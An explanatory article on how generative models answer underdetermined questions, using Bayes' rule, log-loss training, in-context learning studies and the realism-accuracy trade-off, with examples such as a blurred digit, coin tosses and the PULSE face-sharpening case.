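# How generative models answer underdetermined questions, and when their answers fail

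## Underdetermined questions and plausible answers

A question is underdetermined when the evidence is compatible with more than one answer. For example, two unknown numbers that sum to 10 could be 3 and 7, 9.5 and 0.5, or −20 and 30. The possible pairs form an infinite straight line on a graph, and the equation is not enough to determine which point is correct. If we also know that the numbers are the ages, in whole years, of two children in one family, only six pairs remain, from 0 and 10 to 5 and 5. All six fit the sum equally well, but 4 and 6 is a better guess than 0 and 10 because a two-year gap between siblings is far more common than a ten-year gap.

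Philosophers of science have long studied the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the textbook example of a shopper who spends $10 on apples that cost $1 each and oranges that cost $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits four different baskets containing some of each fruit. Following the philosopher Douven, *Underdetermination in Science* defines one class of propositions as underdetermining a second if and only if knowing everything in the first is not enough to know what is in the second. For example, a passenger who knows only that the train is late cannot tell whether the engine, a staff shortage or a signal caused the delay. An announcement would settle that question, but others stay open however much evidence of the same kind comes in.

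People now ask generative models underdetermined questions every day. A generative model is a computer program that learns patterns from examples and produces new text, images or sound of the same kind. A user might ask one to sharpen a bad photograph or write a story from a one-line request. The result is detailed and believable, although the photograph or request contained only a fraction of that detail. Developers train these models, at least at first, only to predict data. It is largely a question of probability why prediction alone should lead to believable answers, and when those answers go wrong.

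### Working backwards from evidence

Much of the vocabulary comes from the mathematics of inverse problems, in which one starts from a measurement and tries to recover whatever produced it. Bednarski and Roith (2025), in *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems*, write the relation as

f = Au + ε

where u is the unknown quantity, f is the measurement, ε is noise and A is the forward model: the rule that turns a true state of affairs into the evidence we observe. For the two numbers, the forward model is addition. For a blurred photograph, it is an averaging of each point with its neighbours. In a CT scan, it adds up how strongly the body absorbs X-rays along each line through it. Applying a forward model is usually easy, and the trouble starts when one tries to undo it.

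In 1902, the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard defined a problem as well-posed if a solution exists for every measurement, is unique, and changes continuously with the measurement, so that a tiny change in the data cannot make the answer jump. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. Schönlieb and Shumaylov (2025) observe in *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* that most practical problems in science and engineering fail at least one.

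Existence fails when noise makes the data inconsistent. If two readings of the same rod are 10.1 cm and 10.2 cm, no single length fits both exactly. Uniqueness fails when there are more unknowns than equations, as when only the sum of two numbers is known. Stability fails when a small error in the data causes a large error in the answer. Bednarski and Roith illustrate this with recovering a signal from its running total, which requires differentiating the total. If the total contains a ripple that repeats k times over the record, the error in the recovered signal is 2πk times as high as the ripple. A ripple of height 0.01 that repeats a hundred times is barely visible in the total, but it produces an error of about 6.3.

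Deblurring has this last defect, instability. A Gaussian blur (the standard mathematical model of an out-of-focus lens) shrinks fine detail to almost nothing, and undoing it means dividing by very small numbers, which magnifies the noise along with the detail. The sharp image could in principle be recovered if there were no noise, but with noise, many sharp images fit the blurred one about as well as the true image does, so in practice the instability leaves the problem without a unique solution.

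Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, call the set of realistic answers that fit a measurement its feasible set. In their work, these answers are the realistic images that could have produced the measurement with some permitted amount of noise. They worked partly with MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, which they blurred and shrank to 12 by 12. Without noise, no two digits gave the same small picture, so each feasible set held only one image within the collection. But the nearest small pictures were only 0.2 to 0.4 apart, measured as the straight-line distance between their lists of pixel values. Noise can make two pictures coincide if it can move each of them half the distance to the other. Noise of size 0.3, which is negligible beside the pixel values of a typical image, can therefore make any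 two small pictures less than 0.6 apart coincide, which puts different originals into one feasible set.

### A digit that could be a 3 or an 8

Iagaru and colleagues imagine a user asking about a sharpened digit, "Did the decoder miss the detail turning the 3 into an 8?" (They use "decoder" for any program that turns a measurement back into an image.) Suppose an archive of scanned forms contains a handwritten digit so blurred that it fits a 3 and an 8 equally well and fits nothing else. The feasible set then holds both 3s and 8s, and choosing between them requires knowing something about the archive.

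The prior is how probable each answer was before the evidence came in. Say that 14% of the digits in the archive are 3s and 6% are 8s. The posterior is how probable each answer is once we take the evidence into account, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(answer | evidence) = P(evidence | answer) × P(answer) ÷ P(evidence)

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor on the right, the likelihood, comes from the forward model. It is the chance that a real 3, once written and scanned, would come out as this smudge. Suppose that chance is 2% for a 3 and also 2% for an 8. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.02 × 0.14 = 0.0028 for the 3 and 0.02 × 0.06 = 0.0012 for the 8. These add up to 0.0040, the probability of the smudge, and dividing each by that total gives a posterior of 70% for the 3 and 30% for the 8. The two likelihoods are equal, so they cancel, and the preference for a 3 comes entirely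 from the prior.

The posterior depends on both how common each digit is and how well it fits the smudge. If the smudge fitted an 8 twice as well as a 3, the posterior would be 54% to 46% in favour of the 3. In an archive where 3s and 8s are equally common, the original smudge would give 50% to 50%. The figure of 70% also covers many possible images of a 3, such as flat-topped and slanted ones, and a program that has to output a picture must choose one of them.

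The support of a distribution is the set of cases to which it gives probability above zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a case with zero prior probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. If a clerk is certain that the archive contains no 8s, then 8s are outside the support of the clerk's prior, and the clerk will never read a digit as an 8, even from a perfectly sharp scan. A prior that makes 8s rare does much less damage, because good enough evidence can overcome it.

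Calibration is one way to test whether probabilities are right. Probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that claims given a 70% probability are true 70% of the time. If a calibrated reader gives each of 1,000 smudges like this one a 70% chance of being a 3, about 700 should turn out to be 3s when checked against the original paper forms. The posterior is calibrated when the prior and the forward model both match the archive. But calibrated probabilities can still be uninformative. A clerk who never looks at the scans and gives every digit a 14% chance of being a 3 is also calibrated if 14% of the archive's digits are 3s.

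### Models that learn the prior from examples

One can estimate a prior over digits by counting how often each occurs. Counting doesn't work for photographs or novels, because almost every one occurs only once. A generative model instead learns an approximate prior from examples. The textbook chapter *Generative AI and diffusion* contrasts generative models with older image priors, which took an image and returned a score for how natural it looked. A generative model can also produce new images. Given a condition, such as a caption or a blurred original, it favours images that fit the condition. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* describes the general case as a prior over the world that returns worlds satisfying some condition, weighted by how likely they are.

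The main cases are language models and image diffusion models. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of the drawn tokens. To train an image diffusion model, developers add random noise to clean images, and the model learns to predict that noise. To produce an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, usually mixing in a little fresh noise at each step, until a picture is left. According to the chapter, the designs differ because text comes in discrete units with a natural order, whereas an image has no obvious first pixel.

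Both designs guess unknown data from known data. The Citizens and Technology Lab's *Statistical Inference and (In)correctness* (2026) treats such inference as the common foundation of modern generative AI, and stresses that it cannot succeed unless a predictable relationship links the known to the unknown. Errors in a learned prior also carry over into the answers. *Error Analysis of Bayesian Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the resulting error in the posterior shrinks at the same rate as the error in the prior. This is reassuring only if the prior keeps improving on the relevant kind of data.

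Language has the same structure as the blurred digit, although the forward model is less obvious. If someone tears out every page of a book after the first, the forward model is the tearing, which keeps the opening and deletes the rest. The feasible set is every realistic book with that opening, and a language model that continues the page gives one answer from that set.

A prompt such as "write a book I would enjoy" leaves much more open. It does not specify a genre, a length, or who is asking. If a sentence has twenty places and ten different words would work in each, it has 10^20 possible versions, and a book has thousands of sentences. The prompt rules out some replies, such as a tax return, but nearly everything else in the answer has to come from the prior, meaning what people tend to write and what tends to follow a request like this one.

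The choice seems less difficult at the level of broad features. In *When can a mimic surprise you?* (2022), Johnston considers a reader who has noted the genre of many books and whether she enjoyed each one. From those notes she can estimate how likely she is to enjoy a fantasy novel, even though she could not write one. A few numbers are enough to state a posterior over "enjoyed or not, given the genre", whereas no one could write down a posterior over complete texts.

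### Plausible, most probable, true and wanted

An answer is plausible when it is probable given the evidence and the kind of data the model has seen. For the smudge in the archive, a crisp 8 is plausible, with a posterior probability of 30%. A crisp 1 is implausible because it does not fit the smudge. An ornate medieval numeral that would blur into the same smudge is also implausible, because the archive holds nothing like it.

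Any exact long text or image has a minute probability, so a long answer counts as plausible if it has the features that most of the posterior probability shares. Such an answer can differ a good deal from the single most probable one. Suppose a page has 100 smudges, each independently 70% likely to be a 3 and otherwise an 8. The most probable reading is 3 every time, but the chance that the page really contains no 8s is 0.7^100, or about 3 in 10^16, while the chance that it contains between 20 and 40 of them is about 98%. A reading with 30 scattered 8s is therefore plausible as a picture of what such pages are like, even though any particular arrangement of those 8s is less probable than all 3s. Which reading a program should return depends on which errors the user can tolerate.

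A plausible answer can still be false. If the person who filled in the form wrote a 3, a sharp, well-drawn 8 is plausible but wrong. The course notes *Generative Models for Inverse Problems* warn that "realism is not the same as truth", and add that in medical imaging a believable detail the data doesn't support can be more dangerous than a visibly imperfect picture. Johnston makes a similar distinction for text in a 2023 follow-up, *Opinion merging for AI control*, where he treats "seems right to me" and "is actually true" as separate features that can occur in any combination. He recalls that his father asked GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, some economics questions and spent a day trying to track down the references it gave, which were made up. This is one anecdote about an old model, but it shows how the error arises. Something that looks like a reference is likely to appear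 in an answer about economics, whether or not the article exists.

None of these is the same as what the asker wanted. Someone who asks for the digit wants the true one. A novel isn't true or false in that way, but it can still disappoint. Most books are ordinary, so a model that reproduced exactly the range of books people write would usually let down a reader hoping for an exceptional one, even with a perfectly plausible reply. Her enjoyment also depends on things outside the text, such as, in Johnston's example, a stressful job that on some days dampens her enthusiasm for reading anything.

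## How training on prediction produces posterior answers

A program can arrive at the 70% for the smudged digit without applying Bayes' rule. Suppose a developer shows it millions of scans from the archive, each paired with the digit the writer actually wrote, and trains it to output a probability for each possible digit. Among scans that look like the smudge, 70% come from a 3 and 30% from an 8. If the training penalty is lowest when the program's probabilities match those frequencies, training pushes the program towards the posterior, even though nobody has supplied the prior or the forward model.

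### From log loss to the posterior

Log loss is a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to what actually occurred. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 1 bit if q is 1/2, 2 bits if q is 1/4, and infinite if q is zero.

Write x for the evidence, y for the answer, p(y | x) for the true frequency of each answer among cases with that evidence, and q(y | x) for the model's probability. For any one x, the loss on an answer y splits into two parts:

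−log q(y | x) = −log p(y | x) + log [p(y | x) ÷ q(y | x)]

Averaged over the answers that occur with x, the first part is the entropy of p. This is the loss that a perfect forecaster would still pay, because the evidence leaves the answer open. The average of the second part is the KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y | x) × log [p(y | x) ÷ q(y | x)]

The sum runs over the possible answers, and the result is the average extra loss from predicting with q when p is true. Averaging once more, over all the evidence in the training data, gives

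average log loss = average entropy + average KL divergence

Training can change q but not p, so the entropy is fixed and any fall in the average loss is an equal fall in the average KL divergence. The KL divergence is minus the average of log(q ÷ p). Because the logarithm curves downwards, this average is at most the logarithm of the average of q ÷ p. The average of q ÷ p is at most 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the KL divergence is never negative. It is zero only when q equals p for every answer, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true conditional distribution. If each case was generated by drawing an answer from a prior and then applying a forward model to it, that distribution is the posterior.

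For the smudge, a program that gives 70% to the 3 and 30% to the 8 has an average loss of 0.88 bits, all of it entropy. One that gives them 90% and 10% averages 1.10 bits, 0.22 more than necessary, because it is overconfident. One that gives 50% to each averages 1 bit, 0.12 more than necessary. A program that always gave 100% to the 3 would be right 70% of the time, but its average loss would be infinite.

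Language model training applies the same penalty at each token, treating the text so far as the evidence and the next token as the answer. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so the log loss of the whole text is the sum of the token losses. A model that reached the minimum loss at every position would therefore give every complete continuation its correct probability, and drawing tokens from it one at a time would be posterior sampling over continuations.

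*Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (Müller, Hollmann and Hutter, 2024) gives the same derivation and states that exact recovery requires infinite training data, a network that can represent p, and training that finds the lowest loss. A network that sees a small data set many times can lower its training loss by memorising the answers. For the archive, it would then give nearly 100% to whatever digit each scan turned out to be. Müller and his co-authors argue that the derivation suits current practice better than older practice, because developers now usually pass through a very large data set once, so nearly every training example is new to the network. A network may also be too small to represent p, or the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts its weights) may stall at a poor solution.

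The result also holds only on average over inputs from the training distribution. If one kind of scan makes up a millionth of the archive, forecasts that are 5 bits worse than necessary on those scans add only 0.000005 bits to the average loss, too little to affect training much. Forecasts for a kind of scan that never occurs in training don't affect the loss at all, so the derivation guarantees nothing about them.

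### Averaging over hidden causes

Evidence often bears on the answer through something that nobody recorded. The first page of a book comes from an author who intended to write, say, a thriller or a memoir, and the later pages depend on that intention. In a run of coin tosses the hidden cause is the coin's bias. The correct forecast of the next observation is then the posterior predictive distribution:

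P(next | data) = Σ P(next | cause, data) × P(cause | data)

The sum runs over the possible causes, and the forecast under each cause counts in proportion to that cause's posterior probability.

Suppose a box holds two coins, one that lands heads 30% of the time and one that lands heads 60% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly. Before the first toss, the forecast of heads is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 45%. The 60% coin is twice as likely to land heads, so if the first toss is heads, the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of that coin and the forecast for the next toss rises to 1/3 × 0.3 + 2/3 × 0.6 = 50%. Each further head doubles the odds, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or 4/7.

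| Tosses so far | Probability of the 30% coin | Probability of the 60% coin | Forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| H | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| HH | 20% | 80% | 54% |
| HHT | 30% | 70% | 51% |
| HHTH | 18% | 82% | 55% |
| HHTHH | 10% | 90% | 57% |

The forecast always lies between 30% and 60% because it is an average of those two numbers. Someone who used the frequency of heads so far would forecast heads with certainty after the first toss. The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so any sequence of four heads and one tail leads to the same last row.

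Suppose a developer trains a network on many such sequences, each from a newly picked coin, without revealing which coin it was or that there are only two. The log-loss derivation applies, with the tosses so far as x and the next toss as y, so a network has the lowest loss when its forecasts match the last column of the table. Such a network behaves as if it were weighing the two coins against each other, whatever computation it performs.

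### Learning a task from examples in the prompt

Two papers from late 2021 applied this reasoning to in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits Xie, Liang and colleagues with first interpreting in-context learning as Bayesian inference. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), they give GPT-3 a prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". The model's most probable next word is "Polish", although the prompt contains no instruction to name a nationality.

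Their explanation is that every training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual layout of a short biography, which a model must infer from the earlier sentences to predict the later ones well. The examples in a prompt also share a concept, and the model infers it in the same way. One difficulty is that prompts don't read like the training documents. A real biography goes from a nationality to an occupation, whereas the prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

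Xie and his co-authors therefore study documents generated by hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes from token to token and determines what appears. They prove that the model's top prediction becomes the best possible one as examples accumulate, provided each example gives more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples can hide. The weight of every wrong concept then shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, much as the weight of the 30% coin shrinks when the tosses come from the other coin. The proof assumes that the prompt's concept is among those in the training data and that the model fits the training distribution exactly.

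They also trained transformers (the network design behind most language models) and an older recurrent design on a small artificial data set built this way, and both learned in context. More and longer examples improved accuracy, and in-context learning depended on the training data having hidden concepts. Larger models also did better in context than smaller ones with the same training loss, which the theory doesn't explain.

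*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) uses the same principle to build a forecasting tool with a prior that the developer chooses. The developer draws a task from the prior, generates a small data set from it, hides one or more of the labels, and trains a transformer with log loss to predict the hidden labels from the remaining data. Repeating this many times with fresh tasks produces a prior-data fitted network, which takes a new dataset and returns a forecast in one pass, with no further training. The developer only needs a way to generate examples from the prior, and never has to write down or calculate a posterior.

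They tested the method on Gaussian processes, a standard family of priors over curves for which a formula gives the exact posterior predictive distribution. The network's averages and confidence intervals were nearly identical to the exact ones. When they made properties such as the curves' smoothness unknown, there was no exact formula, but the network had a lower log loss than the two usual approximations and ran more than 200 times faster than either. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach from forecasts to the hidden quantities. Its transformers produced posterior samples similar in quality to those from standard methods that start from scratch on each data set.

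### How closely trained networks match exact Bayes

If this account is right, the exact posterior should predict what a network does even when its output looks unlike anything in its training data. Müller and colleagues (2024) trained transformers only on data from step functions that were flat except for one jump to a higher level. The starting height and the position and size of the jump varied between data sets, each of which held up to 100 slightly noisy points. When they then gave the network points along a sloping line, its predictions rose smoothly, as the exact posterior's did, even though every training curve had a jump.

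The averaging explains this. Suppose ten step functions are equally probable, and each rises from 0 to 1 at a different one of ten evenly spaced positions. Their average rises by 0.1 at each position, and with hundreds of possible positions it is almost a ramp. In another experiment, a network trained on a mixture of flat waves and straight sloping lines was given points from a gently sloping wave. It predicted a sloping wave, again in agreement with the exact posterior. Longer training brought the predictions closer to the posterior, with diminishing returns.

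These comparisons concern only the average prediction. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) compared whole distributions and measured the differences in bits. Feder and Urbanke trained one two-layer transformer on sequences from coins with a 20% or an 80% chance of heads, and another on sequences from coins whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 100%. They tested both on the same sequences from 20% and 80% coins. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer's loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. For two exact Bayesian forecasters with the corresponding priors, the difference was 2.290 bits. The standard error on each figure was 0.015 bits.

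A rough calculation shows where those bits come from. Telling two equally probable coins apart takes 1 bit in total, the information in one yes-or-no answer. Learning an unknown bias closely enough to forecast 256 tosses takes about 3.3 bits, by a standard approximation for long sequences. The difference is 2.3 bits, so the first transformer had gained almost exactly the advantage that knowing its prior should give.

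The harder tests used tokens that each stand for a pair of values. The two values change independently over time, each according to its own table of probabilities. With eight possible values for each member of the pair, there are 64 tokens, and a forecaster who knows about the pairs needs to learn two tables of 64 entries instead of one table of 4,096. When the code linking pairs to tokens was the same in every sequence, two-layer transformers came within 0.124 bits per token of exact Bayes at worst, and four-layer transformers with the same amount of training came within 0.05.

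In another version, Feder and Urbanke used 16 tokens and drew a new code for every sequence, so that the network had to work out each time which tokens belonged together. After 1,024 tokens, exact Bayes lost 0.0378 bits per token more than a forecaster who knew the code and both tables. A Bayesian forecaster that ignored the pairs lost 0.124 bits more. The two-layer transformers, at 0.1430 and 0.1335 in two runs, did no better than that. Eight-layer transformers trained on four times as many sequences reached 0.0402 and 0.0397. The minimum of the loss was the same for all of them, but only the larger networks with more training came near it. (Exact Bayes also predicted much of the transformers' behaviour on sources that they had not met in training.)

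Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) argue in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that matching forecasts are weaker evidence than they look. Before the first toss, a forecaster who knows about the two coins in the box gives heads a 45% chance, and so does one who is certain that there is a single coin with a 45% chance of heads. Only their later forecasts differ. To recover the distribution over causes, Aswadi and co-workers let a trained transformer continue a sequence for a long time, record the overall frequency of heads, and repeat this many times. Each long continuation settles near one bias, so the distribution of recorded frequencies shows the probability that the transformer's forecasts imply for each bias. They tested a transformer trained on coins with every bias equally probable. After 32 tosses with 5 heads, the recorded frequencies closely followed the exact posterior, whose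 average is about 18%. With no tosses, they followed the prior.

Bayes' rule can also choose between whole classes of explanation. Dalal, Misra and Parekh tested this in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (July 2026). Each sequence contains pairs of inputs and outputs, all numbers from 0 to 15. In half the sequences, the rule is a rotation, which adds the same amount to every input and wraps round after 15. In the other half, it is a random one-to-one matching of inputs to outputs. There are only 16 rotations but about 20 trillion matchings.

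Any first pair fits some rotation, so the probability of a rotation stays at 50%. A second pair with the same shift is certain under a rotation but has only a 1 in 15 chance under a random matching, so observing one raises the probability to 15/16, or about 94%. A third agreeing pair raises it to 99.5%. The calculation favours the simpler class without any separate preference for simplicity, because the larger class spreads its probability over many more possible outcomes.

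A transformer with 2.8 million parameters (adjustable weights) learned to do this approximately. The entropy (uncertainty) of its forecasts differed from the exact value by 0.12 bits on average. When Dalal and co-workers replaced the numbers with symbols whose meaning changed in every sequence, the network failed and the error rose to 1.28 bits, even though a header gave the order of the symbols. A network 112 times the size also failed. Exact Bayesian inference doesn't depend on the symbols' names, so the failure came from what the network had learned to compute. When the symbols kept the same meaning throughout training, the error fell to 0.009 bits.

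The changing symbols caused no trouble when the rule needed no arithmetic. When the structured class consisted of matchings that swap the symbols in pairs, the same small network came within about 0.01 bits of the exact answer with either notation. A network could also learn to read the header perfectly when that was its only task, but when it had to combine reading the header with arithmetic, its accuracy was 18.6%, against 6.25% for guessing. The loss had the right minimum in every case, but training reached it only for some computations.

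Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, constructed weights with which a transformer approximates the mean and variance of the posterior predictive distribution for Gaussian processes, with an error that falls exponentially as the number of layers grows. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. In an experiment reported in *Universal priors* (2026), a trained transformer did come close to the exact Bayesian estimates on a problem where the hidden cause was one of two, five or ten possible priors. The difference between its estimates and the exact ones was small compared with the exact estimator's own error.

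Some network designs cannot represent certain posteriors, however long they are trained. Müller and colleagues (2024) note that their own networks fail to count repeated inputs. These networks ignore the order of their inputs, which suits data whose order doesn't matter, and combine the inputs by taking weighted averages. The average of one 4 is 4, and so is the average of five 4s, so the number of copies is lost. That number matters for the two coins, because one head gives the 60% coin a probability of 67%, while five heads give it 97%.

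### Are language models Bayesian?

The researchers chose the priors that all the networks above learned from, so they could compare the networks' answers with the exact ones. Nobody can write down the prior behind the text used to train language models. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, therefore looked for a property that every Bayesian forecaster has, whatever its prior, when the order of the data carries no information.

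They chose the martingale property, which the two coins illustrate. The forecast of heads is 45% before the first toss, 50% after a head and 40.9% after a tail. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the average forecast after the toss is 0.45 × 50% + 0.55 × 40.9% = 45%, the same as before. A real toss can move the forecast in either direction, but imagining a toss cannot move it on average, because it adds no new information about the coin.

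Researchers can test a language model by giving it some data and asking for a forecast, then letting it generate further observations and asking again with those observations included. Averaged over many such continuations, the forecast should not drift from the original. Falck and co-workers give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the forecasts drift, the predicted effect of the drug can depend on whether the company fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first, even though the trial is designed so that the order of patients doesn't matter.

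Falck and co-workers gave the models 50 tosses from coins with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads. They then compared the drift in the tosses each model generated with the range expected from a Bayesian forecaster generating the same number. Most models stayed within that range over 25 tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but models left it more often over 100. When the data were numbers scattered around an average, every model tested except GPT-3.5 drifted clearly over continuations of 50 numbers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also drifted in a test with short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. In a separate test, Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 received more and more data, and their uncertainty fell more slowly than a Bayesian forecaster's would. Falck and co-workers conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

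The failures over long continuations come partly from accumulated error, as they acknowledge. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, its chance of going wrong at least once is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. They also suggest that instruction tuning, which further trains models to follow requests, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the coins than the older GPT-3.

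A more basic reason to expect some drift is that minimizing log loss leads to the conditional distribution of the training text, and in ordinary text a string of zeros and ones seldom records independent coin tosses. It may be computer code, a repeating pattern or an exercise that is about to end. A perfect Bayesian forecaster with a prior over such text could therefore give different forecasts for the next digit and the hundredth. The failed tests show that these models do not treat the data exactly as a Bayesian statistician would who knew that order was irrelevant, but the models may still roughly approximate the posterior for ordinary text.

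In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that language models change their forecasts when the same examples appear in a different order, which exact Bayes would not do for coin tosses. They trace this sensitivity to the part of the network that encodes each token's position, then measure how much it adds to the loss that training minimises. After 256 tosses, the loss of the language model Qwen2.5 was higher than a Bayesian forecaster's by 0.020 bits per toss in the version with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 in the version with 14 billion. With four possible outcomes instead of two, the differences were 0.039 and 0.022. For these scores, they mixed a small uniform probability into the model's own forecasts so that no outcome had a probability near zero.

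After 256 tosses, however, a forecaster who used only the frequency of heads would also be very close to the Bayesian forecast. The two methods are easier to tell apart on short sequences, because the frequency gives zero probability to any outcome that has not yet occurred. Chlon and co-workers found that Qwen2.5 gave some probability to unseen outcomes and was closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the frequency, by the largest margin when there were few examples.

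Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, extended the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. The average forecast drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Including a few separately obtained answers to the same question in the prompt reduced the early drift, as did further training that made the model's early forecasts match its later ones.

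A steady forecast can still be a bad one. The clerk who gives every digit in the archive a 14% chance of being a 3 never drifts, because no evidence changes the forecast. When Kim and co-workers tested repeated answering on a set of common-sense questions without the separately obtained answers, accuracy was 50%, against 78% when they asked each question once in the usual way. With five of those answers in the prompt, accuracy returned to 78%, but calibration was worse than for asking once, with a typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy of 0.20 rather than 0.11. The further training reduced the gap to 0.07. On a set of science questions, calibration after the same training was worse than for asking once when the prompt contained one such answer, and better when it contained five.

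There is less evidence about the most capable recent models. Dalal and co-workers also tested leading language models on their rule-finding task. The models favoured the simpler class as evidence for it accumulated, but their probabilities were roughly 55 times further from the exact ones than those of the small network trained for the task. This ratio is rough because the test used small samples and only the language models' five most probable next tokens, whereas the small network's full distribution was available.

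## Choosing one answer, and the invented details in reconstructed images

Even with the exact posterior, a program needs a rule for choosing its output. For the smudged digit, it could output the average of all the images that fit, the single most probable image, or an image drawn at random in proportion to its probability. These rules produce different pictures and errors.

### Average, peak and random draw

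Suppose the 3s and 8s that fit the smudge differ only in a strip on the left, which has ink in an 8 (darkness 1) and none in a 3 (darkness 0).

The average darkness is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so a program that prints the average prints a pale grey strip. The result doesn't look like any digit on the forms. A program that prints the most probable image (the peak of the posterior) prints a 3 every time, so it is wrong for the 30% of smudges that came from an 8.

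Posterior sampling means printing a random draw, so 70% of the printed digits are 3s and 30% are 8s. Every draw looks like a real digit, but the program cannot tell which smudges came from 8s. It prints an 8 for a true 3 in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of cases and a 3 for a true 8 in another 21%, so it is wrong 42% of the time. (Language models usually answer with a random draw too, which is one way that false statements get into text.)

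| Answer | Darkness of the strip | Wrong digit | Average squared error | Share of 8s printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | always 0.3 | always a blend | 0.21 | none |
| Peak | always 0 | 30% | 0.30 | 0% |
| Random draw | 0 or 1 | 42% | 0.42 | 30% |

The average has the lowest squared error of any answer, and the peak gives the fewest wrong digits. The advantage of the random draw appears only over many cases. If a program draws from the correct posterior for every scan in the archive, 14% of its output will be 3s and 6% will be 8s, as in the archive, because averaging the posterior over all the evidence gives back the prior. If it always chose the peak, the 300 true 8s among 1,000 smudges would all be reconstructed as 3s.

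The squared error of the random draw is exactly twice that of the average, and this holds for any posterior with a finite spread. Write x for the true image, x̂ for the draw and m for the posterior average. Then

E‖x̂ − x‖² = E‖x̂ − m‖² + E‖x − m‖² − 2E[(x̂ − m)·(x − m)]

where E means the average over cases and ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance between two lists of pixel values. Once we fix the evidence, the draw and the truth are independent and both average m, so the last term is zero. They also have the same distribution, so the first two terms are equal, and each is the squared error of the average. Engineers often report squared error on a logarithmic scale called PSNR, on which doubling the error costs about 3 decibels. A perfect posterior sampler therefore scores 3 decibels worse than a program that prints grey strips.

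### Realism against accuracy

Blau and Michaeli proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2018) that this conflict is general. They measured distortion as the average distance between a restored image and its original, and realism by how closely the distribution of restored images matches the distribution of real ones. Once a method is as accurate as its level of realism allows, it can become more realistic only by becoming less accurate. For common measures of realism, the curve relating the two is convex, so the first losses of accuracy improve realism at least as much as later losses of the same size.

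For the digit, we can work out the whole curve. Suppose a program prints an 8 for a fraction q of the smudges, chosen at random. Its error rate is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, and its share of 8s falls short of the true share by 0.3 − q. If it never prints an 8, its error rate is 30% and the shortfall is 30 percentage points. If 15% of its answers are 8s, the error rate is 36% and the shortfall is 15 points. If 30% are 8s, there is no shortfall, but the error rate is 42%. No program could make fewer errors on average with the same share of 8s, because the smudges all look the same.

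According to Iagaru and colleagues, the trade-off suggests that pursuing realistic images increases the risk of hallucination. A grey strip is also wrong, but a viewer can see that it is.

### What the most typical answer does to minorities

In June 2020, people on social media gave a small, pixelated photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a face-sharpening program from Duke University, and it returned the face of a white man. PULSE searches a generative model's possible faces for one that matches the given picture when shrunk. The white man's face shrank to roughly the same pixels, so it belonged to the feasible set, as did Obama's real face. Much of the argument that followed was about whether the training photographs or the method was at fault.

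Suppose a pixelated portrait fits both white and Black faces, and the posterior is 80% white and 20% Black. A program that reports the peak returns a white face every time. It is wrong about race for only 20% of the people in such portraits, but all of those people are Black. The data set the four-to-one ratio, and choosing the peak then removed Black faces from the output entirely.

Random draws restore the Black share of the output to 20%, but they don't make the portrait of any one person reliable. A Black person still gets a white face 80% of the time, a white person gets a Black face 20% of the time, and the overall error rate rises from 20% to 32%. If the training photographs contain too few Black faces, the posterior is wrong and the error carries over to both methods.

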